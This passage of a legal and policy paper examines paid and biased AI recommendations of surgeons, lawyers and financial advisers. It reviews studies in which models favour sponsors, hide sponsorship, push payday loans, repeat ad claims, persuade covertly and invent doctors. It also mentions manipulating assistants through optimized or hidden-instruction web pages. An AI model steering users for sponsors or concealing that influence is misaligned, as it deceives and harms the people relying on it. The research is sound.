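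| E: skew without payment | No breach unless the operator misdescribes its answers | No payment, so no offence | No payment, so no breach of the referral rule | No duty on the operator |

Rules on paying for referrals differ by profession. Suppose a chatbot gives a driver the names of a surgeon, a lawyer and a financial adviser, and its operator charges each of them $100 for a first appointment. The surgeon may be committing a crime. The lawyer is probably safe in New Jersey if he owes the money whether or not the driver hires him, and if the chatbot does not praise him or appear to have matched him to her case. The financial adviser can pay if the driver learns about the payment and the conflict of interest it creates. The operator therefore can't safely charge every profession on the same terms, even if the chatbot presents all three names in the same words.

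The rules differ most on C. Suppose the answer calls each professional "a strong choice for someone in your position" and adds the word "sponsored". The label would satisfy advertising rules and, with the other disclosures the SEC requires, the rule for financial advisers, but not the rules for surgeons or lawyers. It is hard to find a principled reason to protect the driver less when she invests $200,000 than when she chooses a lawyer. The stricter treatment of surgeons is easier to explain, because taxpayers pay for unnecessary operations on Medicare patients.

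Arrangement D almost reverses the order of strictness. Anti-kickback law, which is strict about C, may not apply if the operator owns the clinic outright. If the operator holds only a stake in a separate clinic, its share of the profits might count as remuneration, depending on how the owners arranged the investment. The lawyers' rules are the strictest here because they limit ownership as well as payment. A partnership without ownership between an operator and a law firm would be harder to classify, and the result would depend on what each side gave the other.

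Nearly all of the rules leave Arrangement E untouched, because most of them depend on a payment. If a law firm publishes many web pages for AI systems to find, those pages must be truthful, but the assistant breaks no referral rule by choosing that firm. The operator could be liable if it advertised its answers as unbiased while knowing that they were not. A patient who was harmed might also sue the operator for negligence, though she would have to show that it owed her a duty of care.

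### What each position would change

Someone who favours advertising rules would leave most of the table unchanged. They would want regulators to confirm that a model's sentence can be an advertisement, that a label must still appear in the answer the user reads, and that the operator must disclose a stake in a firm it recommends. C and D would stay legal.

The anti-kickback position would require much more new law. Its supporters would extend the ban to privately insured patients and to financial advisers, which would make C illegal in every column. Some would accept B under a safe harbor with fixed fees and no payment for rank. They would also have to limit ownership to prevent D. Extending the lawyers' compromise to other professions would be less drastic. Professionals could buy space and plain listings but not praise, and the ban on buying praise would bind the operator as well as the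 professional.

Under a duty of loyalty, it would matter less whether giving a name counts as a "referral", because the operator would owe the duty whenever it gave someone a name. The duty would rule out C and D whenever the operator's interest displaced a better choice for the user. It would permit B only if the assistant told the driver that it had searched among paying surgeons, and perhaps only if it also looked beyond them. This is also the only position that would cover much of E, because it includes a duty of care.

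## Whether sponsorship changes what models recommend, and whether disclosure helps

Advertising rules are enough to protect the Ohio driver only if payment doesn't worsen the assistant's choice of surgeon, or if a label lets her correct for the bias. Researchers have tested both ideas, though with flights, books and drugs instead of surgeons, lawyers and financial advisers.

### A sponsor in the system prompt

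The simplest way to sell influence over an answer is to add a sentence to the system prompt, as Wu and colleagues did with a simulated travel-booking assistant. The prompt listed a few airlines that paid the booking site a commission, and it encouraged the model to favour them without ordering it to. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight costing $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one on a comparable schedule costing $500 to $700. The sponsors changed at random from trial to trial, so a model's bias toward a particular airline could not explain the results.

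Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second test, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored flight anyway, and across all models, 65% of those replies did not disclose the sponsorship. The table gives results for five of the newer models. The ranges in the last column cover richer and poorer users and different reasoning settings.

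| Model | Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when raising a sponsored flight unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% |

Claude 4.5 Opus favoured sponsors least of these five models, but it was also the least likely to mention them. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that favours sponsors less will also disclose them. This is another reason to put the label in fixed text on the screen.

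The researchers found no false statements about price, flight time or stopovers in the second test. But some models praised the sponsored flight more warmly than the one the user had asked for, and some left out its price. A rule that only required true claims would have caught almost none of this behavior.

Models also favoured sponsors more when details in the request, such as the user's job, suggested that the user was rich. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight in 64.1% of trials with richer users and 48.6% with poorer ones. Richer travellers can more easily afford the extra cost, but they still get nothing for it. If the driver mentions her $200,000 settlement, the same tendency could lead an assistant to suggest a more expensive financial adviser. Even when a user had only enough money for the cheaper ticket, models recommended the more expensive one in 21.4% of trials.

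Wu and colleagues also tried telling the models to act only in the customer's interest. Many then favoured sponsors less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight in more than 90% of trials. An operator therefore could not safely meet a duty of loyalty by adding a sentence about loyalty to a prompt that still named sponsors. It would have to remove the sponsors or test whether they still affected the model's recommendations.

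Sponsorship can also lead models to recommend services that users have little need for. In another experiment, the user asked for help with a maths problem, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote paid study services where necessary for the user's benefit. Every model tried to solve the problem itself, but Grok 4.1 Fast still mentioned a service in 47% of its replies, while GPT-5.1 never did. Similarly, an assistant might correctly explain to the driver how to claim for a dented bumper and then refer her to a law firm anyway.

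### Asking for a table

*Just Ask for a Table* repeated these experiments on ten models with downloadable weights and two older OpenAI models. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, with a range of 17% to 81%, and the two OpenAI models did so in 53%. The gap between richer and poorer users also appeared in all ten open models.

The replication also showed that the exact percentages depend heavily on how the replies are classified. In a first attempt, the AI model that classified the replies ran out of space for its answers, and the sponsored rate appeared to be only 4.7%. After this was fixed, the rate for the same set of replies was still 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the classifying model. A gentle instruction sways many models, but any single model's figure is approximate.

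In the replication with GPT-3.5, raising only the commission from 1% to 20% of the fare changed the sponsored rate by at most 7 percentage points, whereas raising only the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. So the instruction to favour sponsors mattered far more than the size of the payment. If other models behave the same way, limiting fees, for example to the fair market value that Zocdoc promised the OIG, would do little to reduce bias once the prompt names a sponsor.

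The replication then tested four short requests that a user could add to her question. The most effective was to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. This cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open models and from 53% to zero on the two OpenAI models. Telling the model to disregard instructions about sponsors was nearly as effective on the open models, at 3.7%. Asking it to act as an independent travel adviser was much less effective, at 20.1%, and made no difference to two of the models.

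This remedy is easy for an air traveller to use and works very well, but the driver would find it harder to use. The successful request asked for a table and also told the model to choose by price, and few people want to choose a knee surgeon that way. Without that rule, the model must decide which columns the table needs and how to weigh them, which leaves room for a sponsor's influence. The model was also given both flights, whereas a directory of paying members would leave other surgeons out of the table. The driver would also have to know to ask for such a comparison.

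Even that remedy has no obvious use when the sponsored product is harmful. Wu and colleagues tested how models advised a user in serious financial trouble. The system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders, which make short, very expensive loans, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted them, but every other model did in more than 60% of trials. In the replication, the two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials and the open models did in 958 of 1,000.

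The replication paper tested its four requests only on flights. It argues that a person in distress cannot shop around. The driver might not be able to either if her medical bills arrive before her settlement. A label would disclose that the lender had paid, but it would not reduce the cost of the loan.

### A labelled ad before the question

An ad can sway a model even if nobody tells it to promote anything. Mahmud Omar and colleagues, mostly at Mount Sinai in New York, showed this in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. They gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians, and sometimes placed a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement just before the case.

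*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the ad and 47.6% with it. In four instances, a model went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it. The study covered 258,559 responses, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the overall rise.

The ad's effect varied a great deal between developers. According to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, a physician's summary of the paper (Jeannot, 2026), the ad added more than 20 percentage points for all three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's. It had no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models in the test. These were versions from February 2026, and their successors may behave differently. But the spread suggests that susceptibility to ads depends on how a developer trains its models and is not unavoidable.

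In the subset of answers written as free text, only 29.9% told the reader about the ad, from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Jeannot reports that answers choosing the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's arguments, compared with 19.4% in other answers. So a sales claim could reach the patient as the model's own reasoning, without its original label.

The ads mostly shifted the choice among appropriate treatments and did not clearly increase recommendations of unproven supplements or plainly inferior drugs. A supporter of advertising rules could fairly say that the advice stayed sound, since a patient who followed it would still have received a suitable drug.

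That would not satisfy supporters of the anti-kickback position, who also object to how such payments affect competition. If three surgeons in Columbus are all competent and the assistant starts naming the one who advertises, the driver may be no worse off, but the other two surgeons lose patients for a reason unrelated to their work. Someone who checked the assistant's answers one at a time would miss this, because each answer names a competent surgeon.

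### In the prompt or below the answer

In the drug study, the researchers put the ad in the text the model read before answering. OpenAI promises that ChatGPT's ads have no part in producing its answers, so the study doesn't measure the effect of those ads.

*Advertising in AI systems* (2025) makes this distinction by defining generative advertisements as responses that the system produces from both the user's question and a sponsor's information. Such ads affect the system's main output, whereas a hospital's card below a finished answer does not if the model never saw the card. Under that condition, arrangement (A), the labelled ad below the answer, avoids the effect that Omar's team measured.

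The separation has to last for the whole conversation. If the driver asks a follow-up question and the operator includes the hospital's card in what the model reads next, the second answer is open to the same influence as the answers in the drug study. The same can happen if the model reads an ad in a web page or in the output of an outside tool. Whether an ad can influence the answer depends on whether the model read it, not on where it appears on the driver's screen.

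Showing sponsored products first may influence choices less than people expect. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which frequent e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. A randomly selected fifth of the books were sponsored. The search page put sponsored books at the top, and 22.4% of the people using it chose one. When the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

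When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to take the sponsored books, 61.2% did. The five models they used did this partly by adding warnings to the other books or describing them briefly and blandly, while descriptions of the sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Conversations with more warnings about the alternatives were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, but the researchers did not vary the tactics separately, so the results cannot prove which one worked.

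This supports treating arrangement (C), the paid mention inside the answer, more strictly than (A). It also supports Qiu and Mei's point that a label cannot easily mark a slanted comparison. An assistant might write that one surgeon "has a long waiting list" and another "mainly treats older patients". Those descriptions of surgeons who did not pay may do more to persuade the reader to choose the sponsor than the paid mention itself.

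### What people do with a disclosure

Research on human advisers suggests that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers who had a better look gave them a figure. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. Advisers who earned more from high estimates gave even higher figures when they disclosed that incentive. The people they advised discounted the figures, but not by enough, and earned less than people whose advisers had disclosed nothing.

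The three researchers suggested two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, and they may feel that a warning frees them to pursue their own interest. A language model may not have either motive, but the managers who write its system prompt could. An operator that labels every answer "sponsored" might feel entitled to push sponsors' products harder.

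Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving it. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, yet were more likely to follow it, because refusing would have implied that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when someone else made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. The driver should feel less pressure with a chatbot, since she has nobody to offend and can close the chat. In this respect, a label on an AI recommendation might work better than a doctor's disclosure in person.

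Studies of patients give little more support for disclosure. Sah, Angela Fagerlin and Peter Ubel (2016) examined consultations with men who had early prostate cancer. When surgeons told patients that surgeons tend to favour surgery, the patients trusted them more and were more likely to have an operation. These surgeons also recommended surgery more strongly, so the disclosure alone may not explain the difference. Susannah Rose and colleagues (2021) ran a field experiment in which patients received letters about industry payments to their doctors before a first appointment. The patients learned more about the payments, but their trust in the doctors did not change.

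Disclosure can lead clients to choose a worse loan. In 2004, two FTC economists, James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo, showed recent mortgage customers pairs of loans. Some customers also saw how much the broker earned. That figure led many of them to think the broker's loan cost more when it cost less, and to choose the more expensive loan. If an assistant disclosed that one surgeon pays $100 per booking and said nothing about the others, users might likewise avoid a good surgeon.

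The best evidence that disclosure helps comes from its effect on advisers. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. More advisers avoided the conflict when they would have had to disclose it. Compulsory labels might similarly lead some operators not to sell places in their answers, which would help even users who never read a label. The effect would be weaker for an operator that depends on the revenue.

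### Labels in a chatbot

Two experiments have directly tested sponsorship labels in chatbots. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product ads into its replies, and had 179 people use it for about half an hour. Some saw no ads, some saw unlabelled ads, and the rest saw ads with a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the reply. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, both now old.

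About half of the people in the labelled group said they had not noticed the link, and only three or four clicked on it. Many noticed brand names without recognising them as advertising. One wrote, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." More people tried to control the ads by asking the chatbot than by using the link. Asking seems natural in a conversation, but it makes the disclosure depend on a model that may have instructions to promote the advertiser.

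Participants rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful with unlabelled ads than with no ads, while labels made them trust it less. This gives operators a commercial reason to make labels easy to miss, as the publishers of many advertorials already do. The experiment inserted an ad at every relevant opportunity and tested only one label design, so a bolder label might do better.

Salvi and colleagues tried a stronger disclosure in their bookshop, warning people in advance that the chatbot would promote some books and labeling each of those books "Sponsored". The share choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%. The drop was too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size, so the disclosure may have had a modest benefit or none. The chatbot promoted the books as hard as before, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

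Very few people noticed the promotion when nobody warned them. The researchers scored each person by the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, and gave zero to anyone who saw no bias. The average score was 17.9% without a label and 35.1% with the label and warning. When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, the score fell to 9.5%, and 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book. Hiding the intent led fewer people to choose a sponsored book, but an operator worried about its reputation might prefer it.

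People may have resisted so little because little was at stake. Roughly two-thirds gave up the book they had just chosen when offered a dollar instead. The driver choosing a surgeon has far more reason to heed a warning, but has no knowledge of surgeons to fall back on, whereas most people know whether they like thrillers.

### How far the results carry over to professionals

No surgeon, lawyer or financial adviser paid for a recommendation in any of these experiments. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* argues that findings from other sectors show that commercial steering can happen, but not how large it would be in health. It found two studies of commercial structure or repeated brand choices in consumer health, and neither showed systematic steering. For arrangement (D), where the operator recommends its own business, it cites an audit of AI systems recommending AI products. The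 audited systems ranked products linked to their owner about 0.2 positions higher than benchmark scores justified, a small effect.

There are reasons to expect sponsorship to affect recommendations of professionals more than recommendations of flights. A flight at twice the price on a similar schedule is the worse choice, and some models refused to recommend it. Two surgeons seldom differ so clearly, and the drug study suggests that an ad can easily change which of several acceptable options a model recommends. A model's training data also includes something about every common drug, but it may include nothing about a surgeon who opened her practice last year, so the model could have to rely mostly on her own sales claims.

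People also seem to follow an assistant's lead in medical decisions. Crossman, Weng and colleagues write in *Advertising and large language models* (2026), a commentary for eye doctors, that language models already shape how patients choose clinicians. In an experiment reported in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a chatbot nearly always attached warnings when it discussed medicines, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Decisions about care shifted the same way, with less spending on medicines and slightly more on tests. No advertiser had paid for that slant, but an operator that earned more from surgeons than from physiotherapists could presumably produce a similar one.

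Other features of professional services should reduce the effect. The driver's insurer may not cover the surgeon the assistant names, her own doctor may suggest someone else, and she will meet the surgeon before an operation. A lawyer usually talks with her before she signs anything. These checks give her time to change her mind, which the book buyers did not have. They would protect her less if an agent booked the appointment or if she were in too much pain to look further.

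A sponsorship label is probably less useful for professionals than for flights. A traveller who learns that a flight is sponsored can compare fares and see how much more the sponsored one would cost her. The driver learns only that the surgeon paid. She doesn't know which surgeon the assistant would have named otherwise, or whether that one was any better, so she can't tell how much to discount the advice. For paid mentions inside an answer, this favours the stricter rules for doctors and lawyers over the SEC's approach, which allows paid endorsements with disclosure. For an ad below the answer, a label may be enough, as long as the ad was not in the model's input.

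## Bias without payment: which professionals AI systems name

Rules about payment do not cover arrangement (E), in which the answer is skewed but nobody pays the operator. How much this gap matters depends on how often unpaid answers are skewed, and in which direction. Two audits from the summer of 2026 measured this for doctors, nursing homes, hospitals and financial advisory firms.

### Doctors who do not exist

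In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) asked models to recommend primary care doctors and other providers in each of the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. They phrased the request in several ways, such as asking for a top three or asking whom the model would pick for a family member. They then checked every name against either Medicare's files on doctors and facilities or the SEC's list of about 17,000 advisory firms. They counted a name as a match only if it was listed in the area's main city.

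The researchers tested two models. The first, gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, answered from memory. The commercial model gpt-5.6-terra answered 2,010 prompts from memory and then the same prompts with web search. Nothing else changed between the two runs, so the difference between them measures the effect of search.

From memory, both models mostly named doctors who were not in the city. Only 4% of the open model's recommended doctors and 11% of the commercial model's matched a clinician there. With search, the commercial model's match rate rose to 64%. For nursing homes, just 5 of the open model's 9,081 names matched, while the commercial model's match rate rose from 33% to 71% with search. Search helped much less with hospitals and advisory firms, probably because far more is written about them online than about any one family doctor.

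These figures understate how many names were real, because a doctor with an office in the suburbs counted as a miss. But when the researchers widened the search to the whole metropolitan area, the commercial model's rates for doctors rose only to 13% and 68%.

Even the 4% figure overstates the open model's accuracy, because so many Americans share names that an invented "Dr. John Smith" will match a real clinician in many cities. Ibrahim and Zaki tested whether the matches were luck. Every prompt had asked for primary care, which only 13.5% of the clinicians in Medicare's national file practise, so about that share of random matches should work in primary care. Among the open model's matches the share was 11.4%, no different from chance, which means that it had recommended practically no real doctors. The commercial model's share was well above chance, at 79.9% without search and 97.9% with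 it.

A user would struggle to spot the invented professionals. Many were listed with a title and a street address, and 46% of the unmatched doctors that the commercial model named from memory shared a name with a real clinician in another city. The Ohio driver could look up such a name, find a licensed doctor and not notice that he practises in Oregon. The commercial model also served people in smaller cities worse when it relied on memory. Its match rate for advisory firms was 53% in the largest third of the areas and 37% in the smallest third, a gap that disappeared when it used search.

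Earlier audits of AI recommendations for surgeons had found similar problems. In a 2026 study that Ibrahim and Zaki summarise, Haupt and colleagues sent ChatGPT 40,500 requests for orthopaedic surgeons in four cities, very similar to the driver's question. ChatGPT refused just over half of them, and fewer than half of the recommendations the researchers coded named valid surgeons.

Parikh, Oca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy and Bias in Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Recommendations for Oculoplastic Surgeons*, asked three chatbots in April 2023 for specialists in surgery around the eye in 20 large cities. They discarded 38% of ChatGPT's suggestions, 16% of those from Google's Bard and 5% of those from Microsoft's Bing, usually because the surgeon worked in another city or did not exist. The chatbots named an oculoplastic surgeon about three-quarters of the time when asked for an "oculoplastic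 surgeon", but less than half the time when asked for "a doctor who does eyelid lifts". These chatbots are now obsolete, but patients still seldom know the name of the specialty they need.

Search also costs more. Ibrahim and Zaki paid $20 for the commercial model's answers from memory and $163 for its answers to the same prompts with search, or roughly one cent and eight cents per answer. An operator that leaves search off therefore saves money by giving worse advice. This is a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, but neither a label nor a kickback ban would deal with it because no professional has paid anyone.

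### Records of quality and misconduct

Ibrahim and Zaki also checked whether the real providers were any good. The table shows the results for the commercial model.

| Provider | Measure | All in the register | Named from memory | Named with search | Citations to government sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes | Medicare stars, out of 5 | 2.88 | 3.40 | 4.44 | 35.8% |
| Hospitals | Medicare stars, out of 5 | 3.37 | 3.43 | 3.50 | 10.4% |
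| Advisory firms | Share reporting misconduct | 5.1% | 18.3% | 1.7% | 20.7% |
| Doctors | No fair comparison, as Medicare scores only some | – | – | – | 0.3% |

The misconduct figures matter most to the driver, who has a $200,000 settlement to invest. Advisory firms must report criminal charges, regulatory sanctions and certain court findings to the SEC. Firms that the commercial model named from memory were 3.6 times as likely as firms overall to have made such a report. Of the firms that the open model named from memory, 39.4% had made one, almost eight times the overall rate.

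Much of that excess comes from the firms' size. Large firms have more employees who can get into trouble, and models tend to name large firms. Among firms with more than 100 employees, 22.6% have reported misconduct, compared with 31.5% of those the commercial model named from memory. Repetition adds to the excess, because the model kept recommending a few large firms with misconduct records. Counting each firm only once lowers the 18.3% to 9.0%, which is still well above 5.1%. The 18.3% figure better describes what users would see, because it counts a firm each time the model names it.

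Ibrahim and Zaki suspect that fame explains the rest. An SEC sanction puts a firm in the news, and frequent news coverage makes a firm easier for a model to recall. They could not inspect the training data, so this remains a guess. With search, the model shifted toward smaller local firms, and the large firms it chose had cleaner disciplinary records. Whether the model sends the driver to a firm with a disciplinary record could therefore depend on a setting she cannot see.

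Search may have improved some recommendations more than others because of the sources it found. For nursing homes, 88% of the answers cited at least one government page, usually Medicare's comparison site. Answers about doctors instead cited hospitals' marketing pages and booking sites, and the doctors they named were mostly real but apparently no better than average. This pattern suggests that an assistant finds good professionals mainly where somebody has already published a usable official rating, but it covers only four kinds of provider, and a citation does not prove that the model relied on the page.

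Google Maps records both the number of reviews and the average rating for restaurants, which allowed a direct comparison of popularity and quality. The restaurants the models recommended had about three to five times as many reviews as a typical one, but their ratings were only about a tenth of a star higher.

### What tips the choice between two doctors

Audits of real doctors cannot easily show why a model prefers one to another, because high ratings, long experience and high fees may go together. Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, avoided this problem by using invented doctors. Each prompt described a patient and five family doctors, and the model had to pick one of the doctors. A program assigned every doctor's details at random, so a highly rated doctor was just as likely to be cheap as expensive, and to have a woman's name as a man's. If models chose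 highly rated doctors more often over thousands of prompts, the rating itself must have been the reason.

Seven models gave 40,068 usable answers. Six were small models with downloadable weights, and the seventh was OpenAI's older gpt-4o-mini. The models chose from five doctors, so random choice would pick each doctor 20% of the time.

| Change to a doctor's profile | Change in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
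|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 |
| Fee of $190 instead of $90 | −20.0 |
| 400 reviews instead of 12 | +8.4 |
| Fifth in the list instead of first | −6.2 |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +3.8 |
| South Asian name instead of a White one | +2.9 |
| Hispanic name instead of a White one | +2.8 |
| Woman's name instead of a man's | +2.5 |
| 28 years in practice instead of 8 | +2.1 |
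| Black name instead of a White one | +1.3 |

East Asian names and a link to a university hospital made no clear difference. Most patients would approve of the two largest effects, ratings and price, because they care about them too. The smaller effects are harder to defend, since twenty more years of experience counted for less than a recent review and much less than being first in the list. A directory that passes names to an assistant can therefore affect the choice just by changing their order.

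The effects of names go in the opposite direction from those usually found in studies of human decisions, where women and minorities tend to be disadvantaged. They are also much smaller than the 12.6 points that labelled ads added in Mahmud Omar's drug study. But when Gillani and Baig had the models give a reason for each choice, at most 0.03% of the reasons mentioned sex or ethnicity, so a patient who asked the assistant why it had picked Dr. Sharma would be told about her rating and fee.

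The exact figures for each group need some caution because some names did better or worse than others in the same group, so the models were responding to more than sex and ethnicity. In a pilot, four newer Claude models showed a different pattern, choosing doctors with East Asian names 31–36% of the time and those with White names 12–19% of the time. The pilot used 50 prompts per model under looser conditions, so it mainly shows that results from one model may not hold for the next.

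Audits with real names also conflict on the direction of bias. The valid surgeons in Haupt's audit were disproportionately male and White. Parikh and colleagues found no overall gap, as women made up 27.7% of the recommended surgeons and 25.8% of the specialists' professional society, but the share of women was 15.7% for ChatGPT and 33.2% for Bard. When a model names real people, it favours those who have been written about online, an advantage that the invented profiles removed. Models also judged Western companies more favourably when *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) changed only the company in otherwise identical sentences.

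### Writing web pages for AI systems

Professionals can try to change which names AI systems give. A surgeon can ask happy patients for reviews, or buy fake ones, and a higher rating would help her more than any other factor Gillani and Baig tested. She can also pay a consultant to rework her website through generative engine optimization. Consultants who sell this service report that it works, but independent research has found mixed results.

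In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) had four models rank five real product pages, one of which they had changed. Rewriting the page without altering its facts moved it up by about 0.02 places, practically nothing. Replacing the real brand and product names with invented ones moved it down by 0.44 places. A lesser-known real brand ranked higher than the invented one, and a famous brand ranked no higher than the lesser-known one on the same page, so the penalty was for being unknown.

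The same researchers audited three AI search tools and found that the best-known fifth of brands appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Turning on web search did not reduce this gap. The study covered consumer brands in Italy, including insurers, but no professionals. If the results carry over to professionals, a surgeon who opened her practice last year will be at a disadvantage that better wording will not remove.

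*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger result. The researchers published pages for 80 fictional products on a public website, each in an original version and five rewritten ones, and asked assistants to rank the six versions. Pages rewritten with a method called CORE ranked first 76% of the time on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini, compared with about 17% expected by chance. CORE repeatedly shows a draft to a model and revises the text based on where the model ranks it. The researchers had also let it learn from ChatGPT's own rankings.

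Differences in design make the two studies less contradictory than they look. Monaco and colleagues allowed only rewrites that kept the facts and roughly the length, while CORE could add any text that raised the ranking. Kong's products were also identical except for their text and a tiny price difference, so the assistants had little else to compare, whereas two real surgeons differ in more ways.

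CORE's advantage was also fragile. On Gemini it fell from 82.5% to below 30% when the pages came in either of two fixed orders instead of a random one. Claude, which read the texts directly rather than on the web, ranked CORE last on average. The researchers gave the assistants the pages' addresses, so they did not test whether an assistant would find those pages by itself.

Other research suggests that such gains are hard to keep. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) found most rewriting methods largely ineffective, and any benefit shrank as more competitors adopted them. Ordinary search optimization, which gets a page placed higher among the sources the model reads, worked much better. A survey of the field, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), found only weak evidence that honest changes to a page produce lasting gains in visibility across assistants.

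Professionals may gain more by spending money on what other people write about them than on their own pages. Earlier work reviewed in *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that AI search tools strongly favor independent media over a company's own pages. A law firm that wants AI assistants to name it therefore has a reason to seek press coverage and places in published rankings, some of which are for sale.

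### Is the consultant's fee advertising or a kickback?

Paying a consultant to improve one's own website looks like advertising, because the consultant refers nobody and the assistant's operator receives nothing, though no court or regulator seems to have ruled on the question. Model Rule 7.2 would then allow a lawyer to pay the fee, and the ordinary rules on truthful claims would apply to the page's content. One method that Kong and colleagues tested would break those rules, because it adds persuasive statistics and may make them up. All 80 of its product descriptions contained numbers that the specifications did not support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". A surgeon who published an invented recovery rate would break California's section 651, whether a person or a model read it.

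A consultant's fee begins to look like payment for a referral if it depends on results. A law firm that paid its consultant for each client who came through ChatGPT would invite the objection New Jersey's ethics committees raised to Avvo's marketing fee, although the consultant has much less control than Avvo had over who gets the client. Federal courts have been more tolerant of paying marketers by volume if the marketers do not improperly influence whoever makes the choice.

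That condition could matter if the consultant deceives the assistant. Some web pages contain hidden instructions for AI systems to recommend the page's owner. A prosecutor might argue that these instructions mislead the assistant much as Mark Schena's marketers misled doctors. A court would first have to accept that deceiving software counts, or treat the patient as the person deceived.

Buying a place in a ranking that AI assistants read is the consultant's closest equivalent to a kickback, because someone is then paid to recommend a professional. If a list calls a firm one of the best injury lawyers in Ohio because the firm paid, the firm has probably broken Rule 7.2, and the publisher has sold a ranking, as LendEDU did.

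### What existing duties could reach

Anti-discrimination law is a poor fit for the effects of names. Federal employment law covers employers and employment agencies, and a patient who chooses a doctor is not hiring an employee. Section 1981 of title 42 of the US Code, which dates from 1866, forbids racial discrimination in making contracts and protects White people too, but it does not cover sex and it requires intent. Since the Supreme Court's *Comcast* decision in 2020, a claimant must also show that the outcome would have been different but for race. If an ethnic name changes about three choices in a hundred, no individual doctor can prove that her case was one of them. A regulator that could act on the overall pattern would have a better chance of succeeding.

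Duties of competence and care fit the problem better. A New York lawyer who refers a client elsewhere should suggest someone competent, and a financial adviser needs a reasonable basis for a recommendation. Naming a person who does not exist would fall well short of either standard. But these duties bind members of a profession, and the operator of an AI assistant is not one. A negligence claim would seldom help either. Losing an afternoon to a search for a nonexistent doctor would rarely justify a lawsuit, and a patient injured by a bad surgeon would have to prove that a careful answer would have prevented the injury.

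The law on deception may offer more, because published audits make it harder for an operator that advertises unbiased answers to claim it did not know about a bias. Ibrahim and Zaki propose that the assistant disclose its evidence for a name, rather than payments. It would state whether it had checked the name against an official register or only remembered it, and would decline to name doctors from memory.

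If courts or legislators imposed a duty of care on operators, it would presumably require a web search as well as checks on licences and misconduct. The search adds only seven cents per answer, so cost is a weak reason to skip it. Judging quality would be harder, because Medicare scores only some doctors and researchers dispute what the scores mean. Even a careful operator could confirm that the driver's knee surgeon exists and holds a licence without knowing whether he operates well.

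## How to detect sponsored or biased recommendations

Every rule on AI recommendations depends on someone noticing when an operator breaks it, and users seldom will. About half of the people who tried Tang and colleagues' chatbot missed labeled ads. A drop in answer quality would hardly have alerted them either. In a 2024 version of the study, *Ads that Talk Back*, telling a model to serve ads lowered its scores by only about 2% on certain benchmarks.

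Detecting these recommendations therefore falls to researchers, regulators and rival professionals. They can run a behavioural audit, in which they send a system controlled questions and measure its answers without access to its inner workings. They can also read the operator's contracts, instructions and logs, if a court or an employee makes these available.

### Paired tests

In a paired test, the tester asks a question many times in two versions that differ in one fact, then compares how often a name appears. Gillani and Baig did this with invented doctors. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) applied the method to advertisers, asking GPT-4o to judge how well ads matched a search query and changing only the advertiser's name. On one measure of unfavourable ratings, a large job-search site scored 59.6% and a smaller one 64.5% for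 otherwise identical ads. A large, well-known retailer also did better than the average of five others, though not better than every one.

For the Ohio driver's question, an auditor might change whether the system prompt names a sponsor, whether a surgeon pays, or the order in which a directory lists the surgeons. An outside auditor can change the prompt and the list only in a copy of the assistant built on the model's developer interface. Testing this copy shows what the model would do with a sponsor in its prompt, but not whether the operator has put one there, because the developer interface leaves out the consumer app's system prompt and ads. The auditor has to question the app itself to learn what the driver sees.

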